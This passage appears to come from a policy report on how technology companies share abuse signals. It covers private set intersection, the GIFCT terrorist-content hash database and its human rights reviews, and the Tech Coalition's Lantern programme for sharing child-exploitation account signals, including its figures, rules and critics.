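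Matching images with PSI also takes a lot of computing power and bandwidth. Hawkes and colleagues suggest using PSI to protect Take It Down's hashes. Platforms would need a fuzzy protocol, which accepts near matches, because an altered image's hash usually differs slightly from the original's. Take It Down received about 89,000 hashes in 2023. At Rausch and colleagues' speeds, a platform that checked ten million images a day against 100,000 hashes would need about 95 machines like theirs and more than 300 terabytes of network traffic a day. A very large company could run such a system, but most could not.

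When matching accounts, accuracy may be a bigger problem than speed. In tests on invented records, xDup missed 0.57% of duplicates and wrongly flagged 0.098% of new registrations. If a provider with ten million customers had the same error rate, it would flag almost 10,000 innocent people. Aid organisations follow up each possible duplicate by comparing full registration records, so a false match also exposes a person's details to another organisation.

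xDup also assumes that people's details are roughly true. Aid organisations can check them with community elders, for example. Rausch and colleagues say that matching on such details is inappropriate where people can lie without getting caught, which describes most sign-up forms for AI services. Exact matching on a phone number or payment card that the provider has verified is cheaper and harder to fool, though a determined scammer can get a new number.

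### Where companies already use it

Google has used double encryption for years to measure whether advertisements lead to purchases. Google knows who saw an advertisement, and the advertiser knows who bought something and how much they spent. Using the protocol, they learn how many people appear on both lists and how much those people spent in total, without identifying anyone.

Ion, Kreuter and colleagues report in *On Deploying Secure Computing* that each pair of companies typically ran the computation about 1,000 times a day, with around 100,000 items per side. At their estimate of 0.084 US cents a run, that costs about 84 cents a day. They kept the older protocol partly because it was simple enough to explain to the other companies and nobody needed the results immediately. They assumed that both sides would follow the protocol, and noted that contracts and code audits can help enforce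 this.

Two AI providers could use a count like this to learn how many banned customers they have in common, but not which accounts to investigate.

Google has also used PSI to check people's login details against a database of more than 4 billion credentials, according to Threatpost's *Google Releases Open Source Tool For Computational Privacy*. This is much less risky for users than finding abusers, because the person whose password leaked learns about the match and can change it. In a consortium, a company would learn about the match and might close the person's account.

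Meta has published two protocols for matching records, one of which can process 100 million records in an hour. Blass and Noubir count Meta among the companies that have adopted PSI, but Meta said in its announcement that a lot of work remained before it could use the protocols in its products.

### Whom the members have to trust

A consortium could avoid most of this cryptography by sending its members' lists to a *trusted third party*, an outside organisation that compares them and reports the matches. This takes little computation, and the third party can match entries despite spelling differences and investigate suspicious ones. But the third party can read all the lists, and so can anyone who breaks into its systems or obtains a court order.

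*Secure hardware* replaces some of that trust in people with trust in a processor. The members send encrypted lists to a protected area of the chip, which decrypts and compares them without the machine's owner being able to read them. The chip can also prove to the members which program it is running. The members still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such processors. Ion and colleagues say that companies may be unwilling to trust either a third party or isolated hardware with their data.

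| Arrangement | Whom members must trust with their lists | What a failure could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | The operator and its staff | Every member's full list |
| Secure hardware | The chip's manufacturer, the program's authors and anyone with physical access to the machine | Every list on the machine |
| Two servers, as in xDup | Two operators not to combine their halves | The codes of everyone on the lists |
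| PSI between two members | The protocol's design and software, and in simpler versions the other member to follow the steps | Items on the two members' lists |

Direct PSI requires the least trust, but it becomes harder to run as more providers join. Six providers form 15 pairs, and each pair would have to run the protocol separately. *Communication Efficient Multiparty Private Set Intersection from Multi-Point Sequential OPRF* (2025) tests a protocol for up to 15 parties at once, but protocols of this type find only items that appear on every list. If one provider banned a scammer who then moved to a second, the protocol would miss the match unless the other four also had the same account details.

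Rausch and colleagues chose two servers partly because they can handle many members more easily. They suggest that the headquarters of two large humanitarian organisations run the servers, since some such organisations have legal immunities that protect them from government pressure. AI companies have no such immunity. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American, so if two of them ran the servers, a US court could order both to hand over their halves.

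## Shared hash databases for terrorist and sexual abuse content

Technology companies already share hashes of terrorist and child sexual abuse material on a large scale. They rely on contracts, human reviewers and ordinary hashes, mostly without private set intersection. The databases differ most in whether anyone other than the submitter has looked at the material behind an entry. Analysts at child-protection bodies usually have, but the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) can't look at it because it never receives the material.

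### One entry's path through GIFCT's database

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017, and it became an independent non-profit in 2020. According to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*, GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, and its database held about 2.4 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts.

Suppose a video service finds an attacker's recording of a shooting. The company decides that the recording breaks its own rules and fits GIFCT's criteria, then computes one or more hashes. GIFCT accepts cryptographic hashes, such as MD5 and SHA-256, and perceptual ones, such as PDQ and TMK. The company labels the hashes and submits them without the recording or the details of the user who posted it.

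The labels show other members why an entry is in the database. Incident labels tie it to a particular attack, and behavioural labels describe the content. At the end of 2025, about 92% of the hashes had behavioural labels. Three-quarters of those were for glorifying terrorist acts, 16% for graphic violence, and the rest for recruitment, instruction or imminent threats. Choosing a label takes judgement. GIFCT's transparency report (2022) gives the example of the Buffalo attacker's manifesto, which both glorifies terrorism and recruits for it. Even experts at the same company sometimes label such material differently.

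When somebody uploads the recording to a second member's service, software there hashes the upload and finds the match. It then flags the upload for a person to review instead of removing it automatically. The reviewer applies the second company's own rules, which might allow a news programme to show a short clip.

The second company can give feedback on whether the recording belongs in the database and has the right labels. All members with access can see this feedback, but the company that submitted the entry normally decides whether to correct or remove it. It may do either after its own review, after another member objects, or because extremists have started using the material differently. It may also remove an entry because it no longer has the original.

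A single recording can produce many hashes as people cut, compress and repost it. The database has about six hashes for each distinct item. Almost 120,000 hashes belong to a killing that the attackers filmed in Udaipur, India, in 2022, and about 91,000 to the 2019 attack in Christchurch, New Zealand. A 2023 attack in Louisville, Kentucky, has three. During 2025, the database grew by about 123,500 hashes, but the number of distinct items stayed at about 408,000. Most of the new hashes probably came from versions of known material, though removals could have offset the addition of some new items.

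### How many entries have had a second opinion

At the end of 2025, only about 2% of the hashes had recorded feedback from a second company. The vast majority of that feedback agreed with the original decision. In 2022, when the figure was 1.63%, GIFCT planned to increase the use of feedback.

GIFCT also reported that year that members had given feedback on 34,014 hashes and indicated that the items behind 6% of them did not meet the criteria, which is 0.097% of the whole database. The 0.097% figure would be the error rate only if every entry without feedback were correct. The 6% figure may be too high, because members probably comment more often on entries that look doubtful, and some objections reflect differences between companies' policies. GIFCT warned against applying either figure to the full database.

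GIFCT also asked several members to check random samples of the hashes they had submitted. The members reported no significant quality errors, though a very small number of hashes had the wrong label and even fewer didn't belong in the database. GIFCT gave no counts, and the companies were reviewing their own submissions.

Errors were only slightly more common among hashes that had received feedback than among those that had not. GIFCT took the difference as support for its feedback tool, but such a small difference makes feedback a poor guide to where the mistakes are.

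Most of the wrong entries were borderline cases with some link to terrorism or violent extremism. A separate complaint led to the removal of two hashes of a music video that GIFCT described as not violent, graphic or explicit. Another member had noticed the problem and prompted the company that submitted the hashes to recheck them.

Some entries cannot be checked because the company has deleted the original, often to comply with privacy law. GIFCT's general policy in 2022 was to keep such hashes so that members could still recognise the content if it reappeared. Some companies removed theirs anyway as a precaution. A reviewer can check the remaining entries only once somebody uploads a match.

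GIFCT has limited money for checking. In 2025, it spent about $216,000 on the database and incident response together, so the database received at most about 53 cents for each distinct item.

### Who decides what goes in

To join GIFCT, a company must publicly ban terrorism, let users report content and appeal decisions, publish regular transparency reports, and commit to respecting human rights. GIFCT also expects it to take an interest in technical tools and to support civil-society work against extremism. Members pay annual dues based on their tier, according to GIFCT's *Membership* page.

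To access the database, a company must be a GIFCT member and sign an information-sharing agreement. GIFCT introduced a new version of the agreement in 2022, when it took over management of the database from Meta, and five companies that had used the database without joining GIFCT lost their access.

Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, but GIFCT does not list it among the 23 companies and services that have connected to the database or are in the process of doing so. This doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic decided against connecting, because none of the six other companies and services that joined that year, including TikTok, Roblox and Snap, is listed either. Google, Meta and Microsoft are listed, but GIFCT doesn't specify whether they use the database to check material that people upload to their AI models. X, which co-founded GIFCT as Twitter, left in 2025 to focus on its own safety work.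 It had been on the list the year before, so GIFCT lost a large service where the database could be used to find matches.

GIFCT's operating board sets its direction and provides its budget. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have seats as founders, and the other members can elect up to two more companies each year. Discord and Twitch won the seats for 2026. The board also helps decide when members may add an attacker's recordings to the database during an emergency. GIFCT activated its emergency procedures 14 times in 2025, but opened the database to new recordings in only two of them.

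An advisory committee of 18 people from governments and civil society can recommend changes but can't order them. Its chair wrote in the 2025 report that the committee unanimously wanted more "dynamic and collaborative exchanges" with GIFCT and the board, which suggests that it would like more influence.

A code of conduct governs how members use the database. The public version (GIFCT, 2022) lists the penalties for violations, which range from a private correction to expulsion and legal action, but omits the standards of use for security reasons. A company can appeal within ten business days, and the board makes the final decision, so companies on the board judge other members and possibly one another.

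The rules on what belongs in the database have become broader over time.

| When | What members could add |
|---|---|
| At first | Images and videos from groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list for al-Qaeda and ISIS |
| From 2019 | Recordings that attackers made of their own violence |
| After a 2021 review | Attackers' manifestos, extremist groups' publications, and web addresses that lead to prohibited material |

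The Christchurch attack prompted the first expansion of the database's criteria, because the attacker was not on the UN list and his livestream spread quickly. For the second expansion, GIFCT paid five outside experts or groups to propose new criteria. In its report on the results, GIFCT (2021) wrote that the database "can and must evolve" to cover more kinds of harmful content. The criteria still excluded recordings by bystanders in 2022.

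The second expansion has had little visible effect on the number of texts in the database, which was about 200 in both 2022 and 2025. But it requires members to judge whether a publication promotes a hateful ideology and calls for violence, which is much more open to interpretation than checking whether a group is on the UN list.

### Child-protection bodies and services for victims

Child sexual abuse material is easier to define for a shared database than terrorist content is. A terrorist video may be propaganda in one post and evidence of a crime in another, but an image of a child being abused is illegal almost regardless of why somebody posts it. Analysts can therefore judge most images without knowing their context.

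NCMEC, the US child-protection centre, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, employ analysts who view suspected images and add hashes of confirmed ones to lists. Companies use these lists to find copies on their own services. The analysts can make mistakes, but a company can't add an image to these lists just by asserting that it is illegal.

NCMEC also reported in 2024 that an outside company, Concentrix, had audited its list and confirmed 99.99% of the images and videos it reviewed as child sexual abuse material under US law. This is much stronger evidence than GIFCT's sampling exercise because outsiders looked at the material. At that rate, a list of a million entries could still contain about 100 wrong ones. The audit also measures only whether the entries are correct, and a correct entry can still produce false matches for a company that uses perceptual hashes.

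Outside experts inspect the IWF's decisions, and people who think it has wrongly restricted legal content can appeal. Its best-known mistake involved a list of web addresses. In December 2008, it listed a Wikipedia page showing the cover of a 1976 album by the rock band Scorpions, which featured a naked girl. Several of Britain's largest internet providers used the list, so much of the country lost access to the page at once. The IWF reversed its decision after four days, taking into account how long the cover had been widely available, though it still considered the image potentially illegal.

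Victims can add entries themselves through two other services, NCMEC's Take It Down and the British charity SWGfL's StopNCII, which is for adults. Both receive only hashes of the pictures. Participating companies look for matches and review the pictures they find.

| Database | Who adds entries | Who views the material before others use its hash | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFCT | Member companies and GIFCT | Normally only the company that submits it | A review of the criteria and how members use the database |
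| NCMEC's own list | NCMEC | NCMEC's analysts | An audit that confirmed 99.99% of the material reviewed |
| IWF | IWF | IWF's analysts | Inspections by outside experts |
| Take It Down | People pictured when under 18 | Only the person submitting it | The service holds no pictures to audit |
| StopNCII | Adults pictured | Only the person submitting it | The service holds no pictures to audit |

Victims have good reason to prefer this arrangement, since few would want to send an intimate picture to another stranger. But it also lets someone submit the hash of a news photograph or a rival's advertisement. A reviewer can catch the false entry later, when a company finds a match and the reviewer sees an ordinary picture. If the company blocks matches before anyone reviews them, it will block that picture at least until the review.

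GIFCT falls between these models. Like Take It Down, it holds hashes without the originals, but someone at a member company has normally seen the content. Its members could let an outside auditor view the originals they still have, as NCMEC did, but the auditor would need access to material on many companies' systems.

### What critics object to

In 2020, Human Rights Watch and other civil-society groups wrote to GIFCT's new director about the database's secrecy and the risk of government influence. The same year, the legal scholar evelyn douek warned more broadly in *The Rise of Content Cartels* that platforms that moderate content together can gain more power over speech while making it harder to tell who is responsible for a decision. Someone whose video is removed from one website can usually post it on another, but if the video's hash is in a shared database, both sites may remove it.

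GIFCT commissioned and paid for a review that raised many of the same concerns. The non-profit consultancy BSR conducted it, kept editorial control, and interviewed or received submissions from about 40 outside people and organisations. In *Human Rights Assessment*, Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan (2021) warned that companies using the database might remove too much content and noted that companies alone held decision-making power at GIFCT. The review was mainly forward-looking and did not set out to audit past decisions, so it can't show how many entries are wrong.

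**Secrecy** makes that question hard to answer. Journalists and researchers can't look up a hash, view the material behind it or find out which company submitted it. GIFCT publishes totals and labels, but its 2025 report doesn't give the number of matches members found or the amount of content they removed. In its work on Lantern, the child-safety programme, BSR warned that openness could help abusers manipulate a system and encourage governments to demand user data. Those risks are a much stronger reason to withhold the hashes than to withhold the number of matches.

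Critics also object to *companies defining terrorism*. Governments don't agree on a definition, and some have called political opponents and environmental groups terrorists. GIFCT can use the UN list instead of making its own, but Allison-Hope and colleagues found that official lists focus disproportionately on Islamist groups. Of the about 1,000 GIFCT hashes that had an ideology label in 2022, 97% were Islamist. So few hashes are weak evidence about the whole database, but GIFCT itself attributed the imbalance to its original reliance on the UN list.

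GIFCT has responded by focusing more on what content shows or encourages and less on who made it. This could cover white supremacist attackers who are not on any UN list, but it also gives companies more discretion over which politics count as extremist. Allison-Hope and colleagues were unsure whether adding more groups to official lists would reduce bias or simply harm more people. They spoke to people who said measures against online extremism had made it harder to organise and take part in politics, and they described companies restricting activists' posts for using certain terms or naming certain organisations.

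GIFCT's director, Naureen Fink, emphasised in *A View from the CT Foxhole*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, that GIFCT's founders designed it to work with governments, academics and civil society. These groups advise GIFCT and contribute to its reviews but don't have a vote on its board.

#### How one wrong entry spreads

A case at Meta shows the danger of acting on matches automatically. A reviewer mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to one of Meta's internal banks of prohibited images, and Meta's software then removed the cartoon wherever it appeared. In 2022, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reported that 215 people had appealed and 98% of them had won. Each successful appeal restored one post, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board.

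That bank belonged to one company. GIFCT argues that its shared database can't spread mistakes so easily, because each member decides independently what to do about a match. Its diagram of the process includes a human reviewer, but GIFCT says it does not dictate how members use hashes, and the public part of its code of conduct doesn't require human review. A large company that receives thousands of matches during an attack has a reason to remove content first and review it later. GIFCT has published no rule against this, though an unpublished one may exist.

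Even careful reviewers may not judge content fully independently when it carries a label such as "glorification of terrorist acts", because they know someone at another company has already reached a conclusion. They may give that conclusion too much weight when they are in a hurry or don't know the language well. GIFCT's figures can't show how often this happens, since two companies could agree because both are right or because one followed the other.

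*Appeals* to individual companies don't directly correct the shared database. GIFCT requires members to let users appeal, which helps users of small companies that might otherwise have no appeals process. But the published criteria don't require a company to tell users that a shared hash led to its decision. If a company removes a video because it matches another company's hash, a user who wins an appeal gets the video back on that company's platform. The hash stays in the database until the company that removed the video reports the problem and the company that added the hash agrees to remove it. The user has no formal way to ask for either. The code of conduct's appeal process is only for organisations accused of misusing GIFCT's tools.

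Removal can also destroy evidence. Videos of executions or attacks on civilians may later help prosecutors or victims, but companies often have to delete them after a set period. Allison-Hope and colleagues wanted GIFCT to argue for legal exceptions letting companies store such material. GIFCT was still discussing this with outside experts at the end of 2022. Keeping more originals would also make database entries easier to check, but companies would have to store disturbing material and personal data for longer.

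#### Pressure from governments

Governments can't search or add to the database. GIFCT reported in 2022 that it had received no formal government request for data or access in the previous year, which is good evidence that governments weren't going to it directly. But a government can still ask a company to remove a video, and the company can then submit the video's hash. Other members would see that a company had added the hash, but might not know that a government had asked for the removal.

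Allison-Hope and colleagues recommended checking any material that governments suggest against the same criteria as all other material. They also noted that some people feared governments would use GIFCT to pressure companies into restricting too much speech. The governments of Australia, Germany and the Netherlands are among the current members of its advisory committee. Their participation could make it easier either to oppose excessive government demands openly or to make such demands. The governments involved in 2021 came from the United States, Western Europe, Australasia and Japan, so people elsewhere had even less assurance that anyone would speak for them.

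The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* credits GIFCT with studying its own effects on human rights, consulting civil society and reporting regularly. Participants in the discussion it describes wanted companies and database operators to assess human rights risks continuously rather than occasionally. That is reasonable, because GIFCT's rules and membership have changed a great deal since BSR's review.

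### What GIFCT changed after its reviews

BSR made 47 recommendations. GIFCT has carried out many of those about its policies and organisation, but fewer of those that would let outsiders check the database.

| BSR's recommendation | What GIFCT did |
|---|---|
| Adopt a human rights policy | Adopted one in 2022 and updated it in 2026 |
| Assess human rights risks continuously | Set up a framework that covers the database |
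| Keep governments from adding hashes directly | Gives access only to its staff and approved member companies |
| Explain how the database works | Publishes an explanation and annual figures |
| Remove companies that break their commitments | Began annual reviews of members in 2022 |
| Require human review before a company adds a hash | Described experts reviewing content for labels, but published no such requirement |
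| Let third parties check whether entries fit the criteria | Had members check their own samples and commissioned a review of the database |
| Develop a way for researchers to use the database | Still limits access to itself and members |
| Consider a board that includes more than companies | Added two elected seats, both for companies |
| Publish minutes of board and committee meetings | Reported in 2022 that the board, staff and committee shared minutes with one another |

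The last row shows why a progress report needs careful reading. BSR asked GIFCT to publish minutes so that outsiders could follow its decisions. Sharing them among the people who run and advise GIFCT is useful, but it doesn't inform outsiders. Similarly, the elected board seats give smaller companies, but not users, a say.

After the assessment, BSR helped write GIFCT's human rights policy, reviewed prospective members and trained existing ones. This work gave BSR detailed knowledge of GIFCT but made BSR's later praise less independent. GIFCT planned to take over the reviews of prospective members in 2026. According to GIFCT's *Updates to Our Human Rights Policy* (2026), it now assesses risks, acts on them, tracks the results and reports its findings across all its main tools, including the database.

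The second major review came from START, a US research consortium that studies terrorism. In 2024, its researchers led a working group with member companies and experts from six government and civil-society organisations. GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups* sets out a plan for about five meetings between April and October to look for gaps in the criteria and suggest expansions. START then wrote a report on the state of the database, how members used it and how effective it was.

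This review was broader than the members' own sampling exercise, but GIFCT describes it as based on meetings and consultation and doesn't mention START viewing the images and videos behind the hashes. Without viewing them, a reviewer can judge whether the criteria make sense and whether members find the tool useful, but not whether a particular entry belongs in the database.

In February 2025, GIFCT (2025) promised to carry out START's recommendations on transparency and accuracy during the year. Its report for 2025 describes continuing efforts to improve the data but doesn't identify which recommendations it completed. Barriers to members giving feedback were among the problems GIFCT had linked to START's findings. About 2% of hashes had feedback both before the promised changes and at the end of the year.

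In 2025, a group of investigators from GIFCT member companies concluded that sharing hashes was no longer enough, because extremists move between services. GIFCT drafted a new non-disclosure agreement that would let members exchange other signals, and expected to adopt it in 2026. It also planned a new group to work on audio, web addresses and "user journey mapping", which appears to mean tracing how people move from one service to another.

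These plans would weaken one of the database's main protections. A member can share the hash of an attacker's video without identifying anyone who posted it, but it would be hard to follow a person from one service to another without sharing some information about them. GIFCT has promised safeguards and consultation with human rights groups, but has not yet explained whether a user could see such a signal, challenge it or have it deleted.

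## Lantern and the sharing of account-level signals

GIFCT is still planning how its members could exchange signals about people who move between services. Companies in Lantern, a programme against child sexual exploitation, have exchanged such signals since 2023. They share usernames, email addresses and other account details as well as hashes and web addresses. Lantern has helped companies find abusers they would probably have missed on their own. But companies must show some users' details to each other, and readers can't tell from the published figures how often a signal leads to an innocent person.

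The Tech Coalition, an alliance of about 60 technology companies, runs Lantern. According to its *Lantern transparency report 2025*, 31 companies had enrolled by the end of 2025, including three financial institutions. Fifteen of the 31 shared signals that year. The coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* gives the current number of participants as 35 and shows OpenAI's logo among them. TikTok's US arm joined in September 2026, as MediaPost's *TikTok Joins Child-Harm Protection Platform Lantern* (2026) and 24matins' *Lantern accueille TikTok US pour renforcer la lutte contre les abus* (2026) reported.

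### What members share

A hash database can find copies of a known picture. Lantern also covers behaviour that may not involve a known picture, such as an adult repeatedly contacting children or trying to move a conversation to another app. Companies usually report these incidents by sharing information about the account. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023) lists names, birth dates, gender and contact details among the information companies may upload. Lantern's rules exclude passport and social security numbers, job or education details, and sensitive personal characteristics.

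Lantern does not cover Jon Doe's romance scam. If Provider A had banned him for exploiting children, it could share his email address and birth date through Lantern, and an investigator at Provider B could compare them with John Doe's.

The table combines the 2025 figures with those in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

| Type of signal | Shared in 2024 | Shared in 2025 | Deleted in 2025 |
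|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 141,923 | 574,702 | 18,243 |
| Hashes | 101,285 | 369,230 | 24,905 |
| Account information | 52,761 | 6,941 | 453 |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 367 | 32,729 | 609 |
| Total | 296,336 | 983,602 | 44,210 |

Account information fell from 18% of the signals in 2024 to 0.7% in 2025. The Tech Coalition wants to reverse this decline, partly by encouraging companies to share several details about the same offender. That should produce more matches, since people often use different email addresses on different services. But it also gives every recipient a fuller record of the person.

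Most of the account information in 2025 concerned people who distributed abuse material (3,795 signals), groomed children (2,283) or blackmailed them with sexual images (1,173). These numbers add up to more than the total of 6,941 signals, so some signals must fall into more than one category.

The category of keywords and prompts matters most to AI providers, but the Tech Coalition explains it least. It doesn't count prompts separately or explain why the category grew almost ninetyfold. In 2024 it described the category as keywords, such as those used in exploitative content and AI prompts, so some entries may be single phrases rather than whole prompts. The 2025 figures for particular kinds of abuse cover at most 135 of the 32,729 entries.

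Companies also shared 5,641 signals in 2025 about abuse material made or altered with AI, up from 327 the year before. All were web addresses from social media companies, most often links to services that digitally undress people in photographs. Lantern therefore shows that companies will share prompts, but provides no evidence of how well a shared prompt helps another AI provider find an abuser. The Tech Coalition planned to start a working group in 2026 for companies that offer AI services.

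### A signal's path through ThreatExchange

Meta hosts Lantern free of charge on ThreatExchange, its platform for sharing threat information. BSR noted that this makes the Tech Coalition somewhat less independent, because Meta has to make any technical changes.

A signal starts when a company finds child sexual exploitation on its own service. The company acts against the account or content and reports any crime to the authorities. It then decides which details might help others and uploads them with at least one tag from a list that the Tech Coalition maintains, such as "Grooming (Sexual)" or "CSAM Distributor". It must also record how severe the violation is and whether someone has reviewed it. Optional tags can give the number of the company's report to NCMEC or name another platform where the offender seems to be active. Companies named 24 platforms this way in 2025, up from ten in 2024.

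Since 2024, a company has been able to send a signal to selected members instead of all. Recipients can look through signals on ThreatExchange or connect their own software to it. In 2025, 22 companies used the ordinary interface, five connected their software, and four had not finished setting up access. When a recipient finds a match, its staff investigate the account and decide whether it breaks their company's rules. The recipient can then record the outcome in ThreatExchange or report it in an annual survey.

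One case from the 2025 report began when Meta identified a 17-year-old boy in Brazil who appeared to have coerced at least two girls into producing sexual material of themselves. Meta reported him to NCMEC and shared signals through Lantern, including Discord usernames and web addresses. Discord found and banned accounts. Roblox found alternate accounts of a user it had previously banned for child exploitation content. A database of image hashes could have revealed that connection only if the same known image had appeared on both services.

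Some of Meta's signals matched accounts that Discord and Roblox had already removed. These matches did not prevent further abuse, but they are good evidence that the signals were accurate, because Discord and Roblox had reached the same conclusion independently. The Tech Coalition plans to start counting such matches.

Companies that receive account details through this process can read them. An investigator at Roblox, for example, can read a Discord username that Meta shared even if it matches no one on Roblox. The Tech Coalition restricts who can access the database and requires two-factor authentication, but its reports don't describe using private set intersection or encoded identifiers.

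### What the enforcement figures leave out

Companies report how many accounts, web addresses and pieces of content they acted against because of Lantern. The totals exclude action by the company that originally shared the signal.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies whose data the totals include | 10 | 26 |
| Accounts | 102,082 | 31,504 or 31,485 |
| Web addresses | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content | 7,048 | 17,778 |

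The 2025 report gives 31,504 accounts in its summary and 31,485 in its section on measuring impact. It does not explain the difference of 19 accounts, which is too small to affect any conclusion.

The drop of about 69% from 2024 came even though more companies reported and they shared over three times as many signals. The decline in account information may explain part of it. The Tech Coalition cautions that changes between years also reflect how companies process signals and keep count, so the drop doesn't prove that Lantern became less useful.

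Dividing the number of accounts by the number of signals would not give a success rate, because one signal, such as a web address, might lead to dozens of accounts, several signals might lead to the same account, and a company might act in 2025 on a signal from 2024.

The totals also can't show the false-match rate. For that, companies would have to report how many accounts the signals led them to and how many of those belonged to innocent people, but they voluntarily report only the actions they took. In an invented example, signals lead a company to 1,000 accounts, and its reviewers clear 400 and close 600, including 30 by mistake. The company would report 600 actions, a figure that leaves out the 400 people it investigated unnecessarily and doesn't separate the 30 it wrongly banned from the rest.

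The Tech Coalition calls its totals the "minimum confirmed impact" because some companies don't report everything. The totals may well be a minimum for the number of actions, but they could overstate the number of abusers stopped because they include any mistaken bans.

Two unnamed companies tested signal sharing in 2024. Offenders on the first company's platform kept opening new accounts, posting abuse material and telling people to contact them under particular usernames for more. The first company passed those usernames to the second, which investigated them and acted against 73.5% of them.

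That high rate suggests that account-level signals can work very well when the evidence connecting accounts on two services is strong. But in this trial, the offenders had advertised the usernames themselves. Different people often choose the same username on different services, so a name taken from a banned account would be much weaker evidence. The Tech Coalition doesn't say how many usernames were in the trial or what happened with the remaining 26.5%. Some of those accounts may have already closed, and others may have belonged to innocent people.

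### Rules for sharing and acting

Every company in Lantern signs a legal agreement with the others. A company may share a signal only if the law, the agreement and its own public terms and privacy policies allow it. The signal must also relate to a violation of the company's rules against child sexual exploitation, and sharing it must be necessary and proportionate for addressing that violation.

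The company that uploads the signal applies this test itself. It is supposed to confirm the violation by hand first, but the Tech Coalition suggested in 2024 that companies may upload web addresses from advertisements or discussions of abuse material without opening them. Companies have good reasons not to open such links, but a recipient should treat an unopened link as only a suspected violation.

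A company that receives a Lantern signal has to investigate and find a violation of its own rules before acting against an account. This is the main protection against one bad signal getting someone banned everywhere, but it depends on every company following the rule. In 2023, BSR reported that most participants checked signals by hand but warned that others might act on them automatically. The Tech Coalition has since required applicants to confirm in more detail that they have enough staff to review signals.

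Companies must delete signals after a set period, although the 2025 report doesn't give the periods. They must also withdraw signals that no longer apply and let users appeal. A company can delete only the signals it uploaded, and the annual reports don't describe any duty for other companies to reconsider bans based on a withdrawn signal.

The 44,210 deletions in 2025 could include both expired signals and mistakes, but the Tech Coalition doesn't separate them. After a deletion, it keeps only the date and the type of signal. This protects the person the signal was about, but it also prevents anyone from using Lantern's records to work out how many signals were wrong.

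Each year, companies must train their staff, complete a survey and assess how they protect the data. One company failed to meet these requirements in 2024 and had to leave. In 2025, 30 of the 31 companies met them, and the other had joined in December, too late to take part. The Tech Coalition enforces these requirements, but they cover a company's procedures and don't test whether its signals are correct.

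Lantern's rules on sharing information about minors have become looser. In 2023, companies could not share any information about children or teenagers who used their services, apart from hashes of abuse material. BSR recommended keeping this ban unless evidence showed that sharing more was necessary. In 2025, the Tech Coalition introduced a procedure for sharing information about minors who are the main perpetrators of abuse. The company sharing the information must take extra care to verify that it has a basis for doing so, add a special tag, and work with the Tech Coalition to limit the signal to the company it directly concerns.

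The case of the 17-year-old in Brazil shows why companies wanted this change. A complete ban on sharing minors' details could protect a boy who is abusing other children while leaving his victims at risk. But the 2025 report cites only the growing number of such cases that companies detect, and gives no evidence on whether companies could have handled them without sharing those details. It also doesn't say whether Meta used the new procedure in the Brazilian case.

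### What the human rights assessment found

The Tech Coalition commissioned BSR, which also reviewed GIFCT, to assess Lantern before its public launch. BSR considered child sexual exploitation one of the worst harms in the technology industry and thought Lantern could fill an important gap. It also described several ways the programme could hurt people who had done nothing wrong.

Some companies told BSR that signals often lacked the context needed to understand or trust them. Missing context makes misunderstandings more likely. For example, if one company uploaded every conversation containing a certain keyword, another might mistake an innocent use of the word for abuse. But adding context could mean sharing more private messages, which would expose users and anyone they had written to. A breach of the database could also expose suspects to vigilantes, including people suspected by mistake.

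BSR was concerned about due process because someone could lose accounts on several services, possibly without explanation, over something that happened on only one. The person would then have to appeal to each company separately. BSR thought gay and transgender people, sex workers, people of colour and speakers of less widely supported languages were more likely to face false accusations, because of prejudice or because moderation tools work less well for them.

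Vague definitions make this worse. Companies largely agree on what counts as an illegal image of child abuse, but they have no standard definition of grooming, and people have used the word to smear gay and transgender people who talk about their identity. BSR gave the example of a US company that might ban discussion of transgender health in the name of child safety and then share signals about it. The Tech Coalition's definition of early grooming now includes excessive compliments and intrusive personal questions when an adult persistently directs them at a child. A reviewer would need to read much of the conversation to judge whether this is happening, but a shared username doesn't come with the conversation.

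BSR also warned that a central database of suspected abusers would attract governments. Companies in Lantern promise to refuse contributions from governments and to disclose within 14 days any attempt to gain access. In 2024, the Tech Coalition adopted a policy of rejecting requests whenever possible and disclosing as little as the law allows. That year, three companies told it they had received requests for information related to Lantern. The 2024 report doesn't say who made the requests or what the companies handed over, and the 2025 report doesn't give a number.

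A government can influence Lantern through a member company, as it can with GIFCT. In one 2025 case, a law enforcement request prompted Meta to investigate an abuse network and share its findings through Lantern, which contributed to several arrests. Few people would object to that investigation, but an authoritarian government could try to start the same process against someone it wanted to silence.

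Digital-rights groups had raised similar concerns about proposed child-safety laws, which they feared governments would use to restrict privacy and speech. BSR expected the same debate to affect Lantern. Evelyn Douek's broader warning about platforms that moderate together applies more strongly to Lantern than to GIFCT, since a wrong signal about an account can make someone lose much more than one video. Some companies' lawyers also advised against using Lantern because sharing users' personal data might conflict with the companies' privacy policies.

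### How the Tech Coalition responded

The Tech Coalition replied in November 2023 that it had implemented nine of BSR's 19 recommendations and was pursuing or investigating the other ten. It didn't list the nine. Some later changes clearly follow BSR's advice, including the policy on government requests and the option to send signals only to selected companies.

BSR also recommended that the Tech Coalition publish how many signals turned out to be unfounded and how many accounts companies wrongly removed. The 2025 report contains neither figure.

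BSR also recommended looking into outside audits and access for trusted researchers. Its published explanation of this recommendation is about how viewers report videos on Twitch, apparently because someone pasted in text from another assessment. The Tech Coalition promised only to explore the idea, subject to privacy law. Researchers and non-profit groups still can't join Lantern.

In 2025, BSR reviewed the sharing of signals about AI-generated abuse material. It expected such material to increase the amount of abuse companies find and to require more detailed reports to law enforcement. It also thought more of the offenders would be minors. Sharing signals about AI misuse could therefore put more children's details into a system that originally excluded them. According to the Tech Coalition's summary, BSR recommended clear limits on what companies may share, careful vetting of new participants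 and strict enforcement of the existing rules.

### Extending Lantern to banks

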